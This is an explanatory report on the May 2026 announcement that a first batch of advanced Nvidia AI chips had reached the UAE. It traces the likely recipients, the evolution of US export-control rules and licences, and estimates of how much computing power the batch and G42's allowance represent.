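# The First Shipment of Advanced Nvidia AI Chips to the UAE, May 2026

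## What was announced on 8 May 2026

On 8 May 2026 Yousef Al Otaiba, the ambassador of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) to the United States, announced in Washington that a first batch of advanced American AI chips had reached his country. Such chips train and run the largest AI models, and the US government restricts their export. Under President Joe Biden it allowed only a few companies to ship them to the UAE, partly because of the country's close ties to China. In May 2025 President Donald Trump visited Abu Dhabi, and the two governments agreed on a framework that offered the UAE large numbers of chips in return for investment and security commitments. The UAE, which is trying to move its economy away from oil, wants the chips for what would be one of the largest groups of data centres outside the United States.

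Ambassador Al Otaiba announced the delivery in one sentence of a short speech, saying that "the first batch of advanced chips have been delivered to the UAE" and that more were "on the way" (Al Otaiba, 2026). His embassy published the text as *Ambassador Al Otaiba Delivers Remarks at SCSP AI+ Expo*. A few lines earlier, he had pledged, "The UAE is all in on American tech. We are not hedging." Hedging here means keeping up ties with a rival supplier or power to avoid depending on a single one. Al Otaiba did not name the rival, but in AI hardware it is almost certainly China.

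Al Otaiba used much of the speech to argue for the UAE as a partner. He said Emirati investors had already put a trillion dollars into the United States and had committed $1.4 trillion more over the next decade. He cited two security arrangements. The first was the Regulated Technology Environment, a set of physical, cyber and access controls for American chips that both governments oversee. The second was Pax Silica, a US-led coalition on AI, critical minerals and technology supply chains that the UAE joined in January 2026. The ambassador also promised to "harden what needs hardening" among the country's data centres and energy sites, an allusion to the Iran war. The war began in February 2026, when the United States and Israel struck Iran in what Washington named Operation Epic Fury. Iran responded by firing missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. The attacks damaged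 two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

### The setting

Some news reports said the speech was given at a roundtable, and others called it a keynote address. Both descriptions are reasonable, because the Atlantic Council, a foreign-policy think tank, held a session with Google during the AI+ Expo. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank on technology and national security, runs the Expo over several days. *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips*, published the same day by the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National, therefore describes a roundtable hosted by the Atlantic Council. *Al Otaiba*, Ata's report for Gulf News, follows the embassy in describing a keynote at the Expo. Al Otaiba read prepared remarks, thanked Google and the Atlantic Council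 as hosts, and mentioned a panel on the same day.

The session launched an Atlantic Council report on the UAE, *The new playbook for AI leadership* (Ray, Pan and Brens, 2026). The report rated the country an "advanced AI power", with 17.5 points out of 25, and cited long-range state planning, fast-moving institutions and plentiful government capital as strengths. The weaknesses it listed were dependence on foreign staff, ethical guidelines without enforcement, pressure on water and electricity, and a "balancing strategy" between the United States and China that had created doubts about supply chains and political trust.

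That last finding fits poorly with a pledge not to hedge. It also came from a friendly source. Google supported the report, and the Atlantic Council centre that produced it receives support from the UAE embassy for other work, as Ray and colleagues disclosed in a note at the end.

### The chips, the licence and the Abu Dhabi project

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, is a chip that does many simple calculations at once. Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images on screens. The chips also suit AI because training or running a model consists largely of multiplying big grids of numbers, work that splits well into parallel pieces. A central processing unit, or CPU, is the general-purpose processor in every ordinary computer. In an AI server, it prepares the data, sends it to the GPUs and directs them.

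Nvidia, the Californian company that dominates the market for AI chips, combines Grace CPUs and Blackwell Ultra GPUs in its GB300, which customers buy in racks of 72 GPUs. News reports often use "GB300", "Blackwell" and "Blackwell Ultra" interchangeably, which makes it harder to tell what arrived.

In May 2026, a seller needed an export licence from the US Commerce Department to send such hardware to the UAE lawfully. Each licence permits the shipment of a controlled item to a named recipient abroad, so the known licences are the best clue to where the batch went. Freifeld (2026) reported in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* that the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces these rules, dropped the requirement for the UAE government and approved companies two months after the speech.

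One of the names is G42, Abu Dhabi's leading AI company. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president. G42 leads the UAE-US AI Campus, a planned group of data centres in Abu Dhabi with 5 gigawatts of electrical capacity. The first part is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 says it is building for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, with Oracle, Cisco, Nvidia and Japan's SoftBank. The partners chose GB300 systems for the cluster when they presented it in May 2025, according to The New Arab's *'Stargate UAE' AI datacenter to begin operation in 2026*. In November 2026, Hancock (2026) still listed the GB300 as the cluster's hardware in the Fortune article *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*.

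### What others added to the speech

Ambassador Al Otaiba did not name the manufacturer, model or recipient of the chips, or say how many were in the batch or what day they arrived. The only quantity in that part of his speech, "thousands of next-generation chips", refers to what Washington had approved in November 2025, not to what had arrived. The first batch could be a few racks or several thousand GPUs.

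Within hours, The National reported that Nvidia's "CPUs and GPUs" had arrived and attributed the news to the ambassador, Al Otaiba. The embassy's text does not contain the words "Nvidia", "CPUs" or "GPUs". Al Otaiba may have used them in the discussion, or the newspaper may have added them based on what was already known about the UAE's plans. The embassy later confirmed the manufacturer on its web page *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, which dates from July 2026 or later and describes the May delivery as a first batch of advanced Nvidia chips.

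The chip model is less certain. In *UAE ditches oil for AI to build Global South tech 'bridge'*, for the South China Morning Post, Hussain identified the chips as Blackwell Ultra GPUs but gave no source. *200MW of US-UAE's Jointly Planned 5GW AI Campus Is Coming Online Soon*, from the trade publication Wccftech, noted that nobody had disclosed any details and offered Blackwell as a likely guess. That is a good guess because the November approval set its limit in GB300s, which contain Blackwell Ultra GPUs. GB300s also contain CPUs, so a shipment of them would make both The National and Hussain right. But the approval was for "the equivalent of" a number of GB300s, which leaves room for other models, and Hussain may have inferred the model from the approval.

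The accounts also differ on when the chips came. Essaid's article for The National, *UAE doubles down on US tech and AI ambitions amid Iran war*, refers to "Friday's arrival", and 8 May was a Friday. Hussain put the arrival "earlier this month". Both probably took the day of the speech for the day of the delivery. Al Otaiba's phrase "have been delivered" would also fit a delivery in March. Ata reported that the next deliveries would follow "in the coming months", but that timetable is not in the published speech.

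Nvidia, G42, OpenAI and Microsoft do not appear to have publicly confirmed the delivery. The closest thing to a confirmation is a quote from Marc Domenech, an Nvidia vice president for the region, which Essaid's article places below the news of the shipment. Domenech spoke about demand for "sovereign AI", meaning AI systems that a country runs under its own laws and control, and did not mention a delivery. His remarks also appear to come from a podcast recording that The National's *How the UAE's Aleria is partnering with Nvidia* (2026) had presented on 6 May, two days before the ambassador spoke. In September, Reuters asked the campus partners about changes to the site's layout and protection. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned, OpenAI said it was making "good progress on the infrastructure", and Nvidia did not answer. Since the question was about the site, these replies neither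 support nor weaken the claim about the chips.

The claim that the chips were delivered therefore depends on the Emirati government's word, but it is very probably true. The Commerce Department could easily have contradicted a false claim about licensed goods, and an ambassador who wanted more licences had strong reason not to make one.

### Who may have received the chips

G42 is the most likely recipient. Al Otaiba mentioned the delivery right after mentioning the November approval, which he said was meant to enable the campus. The US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, which announced that approval, names only one Emirati company, G42, and permits it to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s.

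G42's own forecasts fit as well. *UAE a global leader in artificial intelligence, says G42 CEO* (Reddy, 2026) reported on 22 January 2026 that Peng Xiao, G42's chief executive, expected the first batch of the most advanced chips to ship within a couple of months. Xiao described the chips as "mostly Nvidia" and said G42 also held licences for hardware from the American makers Cerebras and AMD. If the batch was G42's, it arrived between late January and 8 May, which may be later than Xiao had hoped.

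It is unclear whether the chips went straight into Stargate UAE. *UAE Receives First Shipment of US Advanced AI Chips*, from the promotional website UAE Preferred, linked the shipment to G42 and Stargate UAE but offered no evidence beyond the ambassador's announcement. In September, Stargate UAE's developer still expected to switch on the first 200 megawatts only in the fourth quarter, according to Al Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026), a Bloomberg story in Arabic. Installing and testing racks takes months, so an early delivery would make sense. G42 could also have used the first racks in another data centre in the meantime.

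A second possible recipient is Aleria, a young Emirati company that builds sovereign AI systems for governments and large firms. It developed within International Holding Company, a conglomerate that Sheikh Tahnoon also chairs. Essaid presented the May shipment as part of a wider effort that included a March 2026 agreement between Aleria and Nvidia for infrastructure with Blackwell Ultra chips. The National had described that infrastructure as intended for use in the UAE, so the batch could be the start of Aleria's order.

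The terms of the March agreement do not support this. According to Aleria's press release of 19 March, *8,640 NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra GPUs to power sovereign AI workloads in US* (2026), the Blackwell Ultra GPUs go to the United States, with plans to raise their number to 16,000. The UAE gets 28 racks of Vera Rubin, the Nvidia generation after Blackwell. At 72 GPUs a rack, that is about 2,000 GPUs, which Aleria's chief executive, Eric Leandri, described as still "to come". The National's *What the UAE's mega deal with Nvidia means for its AI sovereignty* (2026), published the following week, reported the same division. The newspaper's May coverage seems to have combined the two parts of the deal.

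Aleria remains a possible recipient because of an older contract, which Aletihad's *Aleria and NVIDIA partner to build UAE's next-generation sovereign AI* (2025) dates to 20 October 2025. Under that contract, Aleria planned to install an unspecified number of GB300 systems in the UAE, on infrastructure that would operate entirely within the country. Aleria would have needed an American licence too, and the November approval, the only one Al Otaiba mentioned, does not name it. Aleria is therefore a weaker candidate than G42, though a shipment to both is conceivable.

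The third is Microsoft, which had a licence for GB300s in the UAE and had not yet announced their arrival. But Washington granted that licence in September 2025, two months before the approval that Al Otaiba cited, and the chips are for Microsoft's own data centres. The ambassador might have been speaking loosely and included them, but nothing in the speech suggests that he did. In Stargate UAE, G42 would build the cluster and OpenAI would use the chips, so a delivery to G42 could serve OpenAI without OpenAI importing anything.

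### In what sense the batch was the first

Advanced Nvidia chips were in use in the UAE before May 2026. Microsoft disclosed in a November 2025 blog post about its $15.2 billion investment in the country that licences from the Biden administration had let it build up the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 GPUs there. In September 2025, Microsoft became the first company to receive licences from the Trump administration for GPUs in the UAE. These allowed the equivalent of 60,400 more A100s, in the form of GB300s. Microsoft was already using its GPUs in the country to offer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others.

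These figures measure computing power, not the number of chips. The A100 is an Nvidia GPU from 2020, and a newer chip that can do the work of several A100s counts as several "equivalents". The 21,500 equivalents represented a mix of A100s and newer H100s and H200s, so the number of physical chips was smaller. The gap is much wider for the GB300s. If each GB300 counted as ten A100s, for illustration, the 60,400 equivalents would be about 6,000 chips. Microsoft did not publish the conversion rate or the number of chips.

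Several news organisations missed the distinction. The Associated Press' *Microsoft to send Nvidia's top AI chips to the UAE* (2025) reported a licence for "more than 60,000 Nvidia chips", and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Microsoft Deepens UAE AI Push with $15B Investment* gave the figure as 60,400 GB300s, several times what Microsoft had permission to send. Microsoft's allowance was smaller than G42's, even though 60,400 is a larger number than 35,000, because G42's figure is in GB300s and Microsoft's is in A100 equivalents.

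It is also unclear whether the May batch brought the first GB300s into the country. In November 2025, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, expected the company's GB300s to arrive "in a matter of months", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, so they may well have arrived before the ambassador spoke. Aleria was also already running Nvidia systems in the UAE by March 2026, though it did not specify which model.

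Al Otaiba most plausibly meant only that this was the first instalment of the chips that Washington had approved in November 2025. If the chips went to G42, as is very likely, this was also the first time an Emirati company had received the most advanced American chips as its own. Until then, such chips had come to the UAE through an American company that owned and ran them. ARY News' *Microsoft to invest over $15 billion in UAE* reports that when a reporter asked Smith in November 2025 whether G42 would get direct access to such chips, he said this would be "part of G42's future".

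## How the United States came to permit the exports

The chips that Ambassador Al Otaiba announced in May 2026 needed an American export licence because the United States then required one for shipments of such hardware to several dozen countries, including the UAE. The Biden administration had introduced the requirement less than three years earlier and then planned a worldwide system of quotas. The Trump administration dropped the quotas and offered the UAE hundreds of thousands of chips, but took six months to license any for an Emirati company. Two months after the announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lifted the requirement for a short list of recipients.

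### How a controlled chip lawfully reaches the UAE

BIS lists controlled items in the Commerce Control List, where advanced AI chips have the code 3A090 and the computers built around them 4A090. Each code has an upper tier, marked "a", for the most powerful hardware, and a lower tier, marked "b". GB300s belong in the upper tier. Nvidia has most of its chips made in Taiwan, but BIS claims authority over advanced chips produced anywhere in the world if American technology or equipment went into them. A rack shipped directly from Taiwan to Abu Dhabi can therefore still need a US licence.

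BIS sorts destination countries into lettered groups, and a country can be in several at once. The A groups contain close partners, while the D groups contain countries that concern the US government for a particular reason: D:1 for national security, D:3 for chemical and biological weapons, D:4 for missile technology and D:5 for countries under an American arms embargo, including China. Until July 2026, the UAE was in D:3, D:4 and group B, whose members can receive some less sensitive goods without a licence.

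If exporting an item to a particular destination requires a licence, the exporter applies to BIS and names the parties. The most important are the ultimate consignee, which is the final recipient abroad, and the end users, which use the goods. These can be different companies. In Stargate UAE, for example, G42 could receive a rack that OpenAI uses. A company that only pays for the goods or transports them is not an ultimate consignee or an end user.

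Under a 1995 executive order, BIS normally refers applications to the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, which have 30 days to recommend approval or refusal. If they disagree, the case goes to a committee of officials, and a department that disagrees with the committee's decision can appeal to more senior bodies and finally to the president. The order allows 90 days for the whole process, but this excludes time the government spends waiting for more information or negotiating with the applicant, so difficult cases can take much longer.

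An approval usually has conditions. BIS can limit the quantity, restrict who may use the goods, and require security measures and regular reports. The controls still apply after delivery, so an Emirati owner may need new permission to sell a rack abroad or pass it to another company inside the UAE. BIS keeps an export control officer in the country to help monitor the trade in sensitive American goods.

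### The controls of 2023 and the AI Diffusion Rule

The United States first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and extended the controls to the Gulf in 2023. In August 2023 Nvidia disclosed in a quarterly filing that the government now required licences for some A100 and H100 sales to certain customers and regions, including some countries in the Middle East. BIS issued general rules on 17 October 2023. These extended the controls from China and Macau to other countries where BIS saw a risk to national security or a risk that chips would be diverted to someone not allowed to have them, according to *US intensifies export control restrictions on semiconductor and supercomputing activities* by the law firm Hogan Lovells.

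BIS did this by tying the licence requirement to its existing country groups. Anyone exporting an advanced chip to a country in D:1, D:4 or D:5 now needed a licence, unless the country was also in A:5 or A:6, two groups of close partners. The UAE came under the AI chip controls because it was in D:4, the group for missile technology. This mattered in 2026, when BIS wanted to remove the UAE from that group but keep control of the chips.

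Reviewing each shipment separately is slow for data centres that need thousands of chips. In the autumn of 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* allowed the agency to approve a foreign data centre in advance and let exporters supply it without a new licence each time. No Emirati operator appears to have obtained validated end user status. Microsoft's early GPUs in the UAE came under ordinary licences.

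A week before President Biden left office, BIS went much further with its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, though companies generally had until 15 May to comply, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). It required a licence worldwide for the upper tier of chips and divided countries into three groups. The United States and 18 close allies could buy almost freely, China and other countries under an arms embargo could buy almost nothing, and all other countries, including the UAE, could buy up to a limit.

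BIS set the limits in total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. An H100, Nvidia's leading GPU of 2022 and 2023, has a TPP of about 15,800. The basic allowance for a country in the middle group was 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s.

The UAE could have exceeded this limit in several ways. A government that signed a security agreement with Washington could have doubled its allowance. A company such as G42 could have applied for a special status and, if it met strict security standards, built up the equivalent of about 320,000 H100s by the end of 2027 without using any of the national allowance. American cloud companies could have qualified for a separate status if they put no more than 7 per cent of their AI computing power in any one country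 of the middle group. The rule would have let a great deal of computing power into the UAE, but on terms that Washington set in advance and that favoured American operators.

These requirements never applied. The chip industry and several American partners protested, and on 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who heads BIS, told enforcement officials not to enforce it in the meantime. President Trump began a tour of the Gulf the same day.

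The announcement removed the quotas, but the UAE was still subject to licensing. BIS went back to enforcing the requirement from before January 2025, as the law firm Covington described in *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026), and that requirement covered countries in D:4. BIS also left the text of the Diffusion Rule in the regulations for another eighteen months. It had promised a replacement, but on 14 July 2026 Kessler told Congress that the administration no longer planned one, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026).

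### From the May 2025 framework to the first delivery

Two days after dropping the quotas, the administration agreed to the framework with the UAE in Abu Dhabi. The governments did not publish how many chips the UAE could import. Reuters, citing people who knew of the draft, reported a limit of 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year from 2025, at least until 2027. Of these, 100,000 a year would go to G42 and the rest to American companies operating in the country. If those figures are right, the UAE could have received ten times as many chips in one year as the Diffusion Rule's basic allowance gave it for three years, and the new chips would have been more powerful.

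Four-fifths of the chips would have belonged to companies that American courts and regulators can easily reach, which made the plan easier to defend in Washington. This division also meant that the UAE would host far more computing power than it owned.

Exporters still had to apply for licences after the two governments agreed on the framework, and for months BIS granted none under the deal. The Wall Street Journal reported in early October 2025 that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wanted the Emiratis to settle their promised investments in the United States before the chips were shipped, and that the delay had frustrated Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Officials also worried that chips might end up in China. Both concerns may have contributed to the delay.

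The first licences went to American operators. Microsoft received licences in September 2025, and news reports in October described approvals for other American companies' projects in the UAE. G42 was not among the recipients. This order fit the framework, because licences are easier to approve when an American company owns and runs the chips.

On 19 November 2025, the US Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s. It gave the same allowance that day to Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company. This was the week the Saudi crown prince visited Washington.

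The Commerce Department made the approvals depend on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which it did not publish. Pietsch (2025) reported in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* that BIS was "engaging" with both companies about the requirements and would monitor whether they complied. The wording suggests that some practical details were still unsettled on the day of the announcement.

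In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization*, Al Otaiba (2025) credited the White House with the decision, which he said followed "sustained engagement between both governments" and was part of the partnership agreed that May. He is probably right about where the decision was made. Officials had licensed the chips as part of a diplomatic bargain, and they approved exactly the same amount for Saudi Arabia on the same day, which looks more like an effort to balance two rivals than the result of two separate risk assessments.

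The approval covered about a third of the chips G42 was reportedly due in one year under the framework, and 7 per cent of the yearly total for the country. It permitted the purchase but did not guarantee that Nvidia would have the chips ready. The ambassador announced a delivery almost six months later. G42 had to satisfy the conditions, Nvidia had other customers waiting, and the Iran war broke out in February, but neither the companies nor the governments have said whether any of these delayed the chips.

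| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 17 October 2023 | BIS requires licences for advanced chips sent to the UAE and other countries in its D:1 and D:4 groups |
| 13 January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule takes effect, with compliance due on 15 May |
| 13 May 2025 | The Trump administration announces the rule's rescission |
| 15 May 2025 | The United States and the UAE agree on their framework |
| September–October 2025 | BIS licenses chips for American operators in the UAE |
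| 19 November 2025 | The Commerce Department approves up to the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s for G42 |
| 8 May 2026 | Ambassador Al Otaiba announces the first delivery |
| 10 July 2026 | BIS drops the licence requirement for listed recipients |
| 19 November 2026 | BIS formally removes the AI Diffusion Rule and restricts remote access for Chinese companies |
| 6 April 2027 | The licence-free status of G42 and Core42 expires unless BIS acts |

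### The rule of 10 July 2026

The July rule changed the UAE's position more than any single licence had. BIS put it into force on 10 July 2026 and published it four days later in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*. BIS justified the rule by citing decades of cooperation against Iran, the UAE's "key role" during Operation Epic Fury, more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States and the country's own system of export controls. It added that the licence-free access to chips was consistent with the May 2025 framework.

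BIS took the UAE out of groups D:3 and D:4 and put it into A:5. For most sensitive goods, exporters to A:5 countries can use a broad exemption called Strategic Trade Authorization, or STA, which lets them ship many military and dual-use items without an individual licence if they meet certification and record-keeping conditions. For the UAE, BIS limited STA to recipients it names. The change covers much more than AI, including satellites, drones and equipment for oil production and desalination.

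The UAE's promotion to A:5 would by itself have ended the licence requirement for chips, because the version BIS was enforcing did not apply to countries in that group. To keep the requirement for lower-tier chips, BIS named the UAE in the relevant paragraph. For upper-tier chips, including those in the GB300, it relied on the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide requirement, which it chose to enforce only against the UAE. The administration had announced the end of that rule fourteen months earlier but had never deleted it.

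The rule therefore did not open the UAE to advanced chips in general. The licence requirement remains for everyone except the recipients in a new annex, Supplement No. 8. These fall into three categories:

- **The Emirati government.** Its agencies, including the Ministry of Defence and the armed forces, can receive both advanced chips and goods under STA. State-owned corporations, government contractors and grantees do not share in this approval.
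- **G42 and Core42.** Both can receive advanced chips without a licence but cannot use STA. Core42 is G42's cloud and data centre subsidiary.
- **Eight American companies.** Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI can receive chips without a licence and use STA.

The approval of an American company extends to all its subsidiaries, but for G42, BIS named only the holding company, G42 Cloud Technology and Core42. An exporter shipping to another part of the G42 group would be unwise to assume the exemption applies.

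Both the ultimate consignee and every end user must be on the list. The law firm Skadden stressed to its clients that exporters must check each end user and "not just the purchaser" (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, 2026, *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*). A listed company therefore cannot lawfully serve as a front for an unlisted one. The separate rules on dangerous end uses and end users also still apply to listed companies. For instance, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will train models for a Chinese company's military-intelligence work.

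MGX, an Abu Dhabi company that invests in AI and technology, is also linked to Sheikh Tahnoon. BIS did not put it on the list but wrote that it "intends to favorably review" licence applications involving the company for chips and servers in the UAE. BIS gave no reason for singling out MGX. The statement appears only in the introduction to the rule, and Morgan Lewis concluded that each transaction still needs its own review. This leaves MGX better placed than an ordinary applicant but worse placed than G42.

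Other companies can ask to join the list. The commerce secretary has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. BIS then has five days to tell the applicant. The Departments of Defense and Energy, which take part in ordinary licence reviews, have no stated role. A company could therefore gain standing permission to receive chips through a faster process, involving fewer departments, than a single licensed shipment requires.

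The rule also sets no limit on quantity. The ceiling of 35,000 GB300s no longer applies while G42's exemption lasts, though Nvidia's supply and Abu Dhabi's electricity still limit how many the company can import. BIS had imposed its security and reporting requirements on G42 as licence conditions, so they do not automatically apply to shipments made without a licence. G42's promises to the two governments may cover the same requirements, but the rule does not include them.

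### The 2027 expiry

G42 and Core42 stay on the list only until 6 April 2027, 270 days after the rule took effect. The American companies and the Emirati government have no such deadline. BIS explained in the rule's introduction that if the two firms "fail to become U.S. companies" by then, they must apply again to keep their status. The rule does not define what it means to become a US company. It could mean incorporating in the United States, moving the headquarters there or coming under American ownership, and these would have very different consequences for who controls the chips. The talks on American ownership of G42 bear on the UAE's commitment to American technology.

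The annex differs slightly from the introduction, and the difference may be important. Under the annex, which is the binding part, the approval lapses on 6 April 2027 "absent subsequent notice by BIS", with no mention of the companies becoming American. Read literally, this means the two companies could become US firms in time and still lose their status if BIS issued no notice, or remain Emirati and keep it if BIS issued one. The date is best understood as a deadline that gives Washington bargaining power, since BIS can extend it or let it pass.

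The published rule gives the expiry date as 6 April 2027 both times it states it, but some legal summaries differ. Egan and colleagues give 10 April, and Morgan Lewis counts the 270 days twice, which would move the date to the beginning of 2028.

If the approval lapses, G42 can keep the chips that arrived lawfully, because the exemption concerns their export and transfer. New shipments would need a licence again. G42 might still be able to use what remains of its November 2025 allowance, since BIS licences usually last four years, but that licence's expiry date is not public.

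### One rack, three recipients

To see the rule's effect, suppose an exporter wants to send a single rack of 72 GB300 GPUs to a data centre in Abu Dhabi, and the recipient will also be the only end user.

| Recipient and user | Before 10 July 2026 | From 10 July 2026 | After 6 April 2027, without further action by BIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core42 | Licence needed | No licence needed | Licence needed |
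| OpenAI's Emirati subsidiary | Licence needed | No licence needed | No licence needed |
| An unlisted Emirati firm | Licence needed | Licence needed | Licence needed |

Before the rule, shipments to OpenAI needed an export licence even though it is an American company. The requirement depended on the destination, so Microsoft also needed licences for its own data centres. American ownership could make approval more likely, but the exporter still had to apply and wait.

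Under the rule, an exporter can ship to Core42 or OpenAI's subsidiary once it has checked that the recipient is on the list and found no sign of a forbidden use. The rule does almost nothing for unlisted firms such as Aleria, which has its own order for Nvidia systems. A supplier to one of these firms must still go through the full review, unless the firm first persuades the commerce secretary to add it to the list.

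In practice, one firm may receive the hardware and another may use it. If Core42 receives the rack and OpenAI uses it, as might happen in Stargate UAE, no licence is necessary for now because both are on the list. The exemption does not apply if Core42 receives the rack for the unlisted firm to run itself. If Core42 loses its status in April 2027, a new rack for OpenAI's use will need a licence whenever Core42 is the ultimate consignee, even though OpenAI remains on the list. The partners could perhaps avoid this by having OpenAI's subsidiary receive the hardware, but G42 would probably then have less control over it.

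The rule restricts who in the UAE can possess advanced chips much more than who can use them. The unlisted firm could probably still rent computing time on Core42's rack without a licence, because BIS has long held that providing computing power over a network is not an export of the hardware.

### Changes up to December 2026

The list has stayed the same, as far as is publicly known. A late August copy of the regulations, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 740* (2026), contains the same companies and expiry date, and the bureau does not appear to have announced any additions since.

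On 19 November 2026 a further rule came into force, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), aimed at Chinese companies that rent chips abroad instead of importing them. Export controls had not previously stopped data centres from selling such access, as the law firm Wiley explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

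"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 H100s, and far fewer of the newest chips. BIS counts data centres together if they are linked to work as one. Operators already selling this much to such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers, are exempt.

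The new rule very probably also applies to the companies in Supplement No. 8, because BIS placed it in part 744 of the export regulations, and the July rule expressly kept that part's requirements in force for listed recipients. G42 or Microsoft can therefore import chips without a licence for its own Emirati data centres, but not to serve a large Chinese customer.

The November rule also finally deleted the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement, on which BIS had based its control of upper-tier chips for unlisted firms in the UAE. BIS described new requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil as "in addition to the current license requirements", so it almost certainly meant to keep the UAE requirement. But its summary of the rule does not mention the UAE, so an exporter with an unlisted Emirati customer would want to check the amended paragraph before shipping.

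In the rule, BIS warned that if the government of any country with favourable treatment tolerates evasion, the Commerce Department may impose new licence requirements or downgrade the country's status. BIS placed the UAE in A:5 through a regulation issued without public notice or comment, and it could remove the country in the same way.

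## How much computing power is involved

Ambassador Al Otaiba did not say how many chips were in the batch he announced in May 2026, but the approval for it limits its size. If the chips were GB300s for G42, the batch probably contained fewer than 35,000 GPUs, and perhaps far fewer. The full allowance would give G42 only about 6 per cent of the computing power of the largest American AI data centre, but roughly as much as one of the largest data centres in China.

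### The GB300 rack

A GB300 rack is a cabinet that holds 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. Fast links between the GPUs let software treat them almost as a single very large processor, which helps because the largest AI models do not fit in the memory of one GPU. The racks can train models, but in their joint announcement, SoftBank Group's *Global Tech Alliance Launches Stargate UAE* (2025), the companies behind Stargate UAE emphasised fast inference, which means running finished models for users. Answers also arrive faster over shorter distances, and nearly half the world's population lives within 3,200 kilometres of the UAE, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025).

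Each rack draws about 140 kilowatts, according to an estimate from the analyst firm TrendForce reported by The New Arab. About a hundred American homes use that much on average. Fans cannot remove so much heat from one cabinet, so liquid flowing through metal plates on the chips carries it away. Many older data centres could not house such racks without major changes. Modern AI servers tend to pack in more than ten times as much power as the industry average, according to *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026).

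### How large the first batch could have been

The delivery could plausibly range from one rack of 72 GPUs to G42's full allowance from November 2025, the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s. The full allowance would fill about 486 racks and draw about 68 megawatts, at 140 kilowatts per rack.

The range is very wide, and no public figure narrows it much. Al Otaiba said that more chips were on the way, so the batch was probably well short of the full allowance. It was probably also more than a single rack, since an ambassador would be unlikely to announce so small a delivery. As an illustration, a mid-range batch of 5,000 GPUs would fill about 69 racks and draw just under 10 megawatts.

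To compare different chips, Cottier and Bye, who write for the research group Epoch AI, count one Blackwell Ultra GPU as about 2.5 H100s. At that rate, the illustrative batch would equal 12,500 H100s, and the full allowance about 88,000.

### One GPU or two

These figures assume that a "GB300" is one GPU. The name can also mean an Nvidia unit that combines one Grace CPU with two Blackwell Ultra GPUs. If the Commerce Department was counting those units, G42 could buy 70,000 GPUs, which would fill about 972 racks and draw 136 megawatts.

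The sources mostly support the lower figure. The US Commerce Department wrote of "Nvidia Blackwell chips (GB300s)", and Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025) called them "GB300 processors". SpaceX used the same term in a stock market filing on the size of its Colossus 2 data centre. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) quotes the company's figures of 110,000 GB300 processors and 220 megawatts, which is 2 kilowatts per processor. TrendForce's estimate for a rack works out at 1.9 kilowatts per GPU, and a unit with two GPUs would need almost 4 kilowatts, so SpaceX must have been counting single GPUs.

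The main evidence for the higher figure is G42's plan for the chips. Two days after the approval, Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 secures Nvidia chips but says needs far more* (2025) reported that the company had obtained the chips it needed to deliver the first phase of the campus. If that meant the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE, 35,000 GPUs would be far too few. At 140 kilowatts a rack, 200 megawatts can supply about 1,400 racks, or 100,000 GPUs, so 35,000 would use only about a third of the power.

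The 70,000 GPUs would match the advertised 200 megawatts much better. Their racks would draw 136 megawatts, or 191 megawatts in total if cooling and other equipment needed another 40 per cent. But the match is this close only if the 200 megawatts includes cooling, and the partners have not said whether it does.

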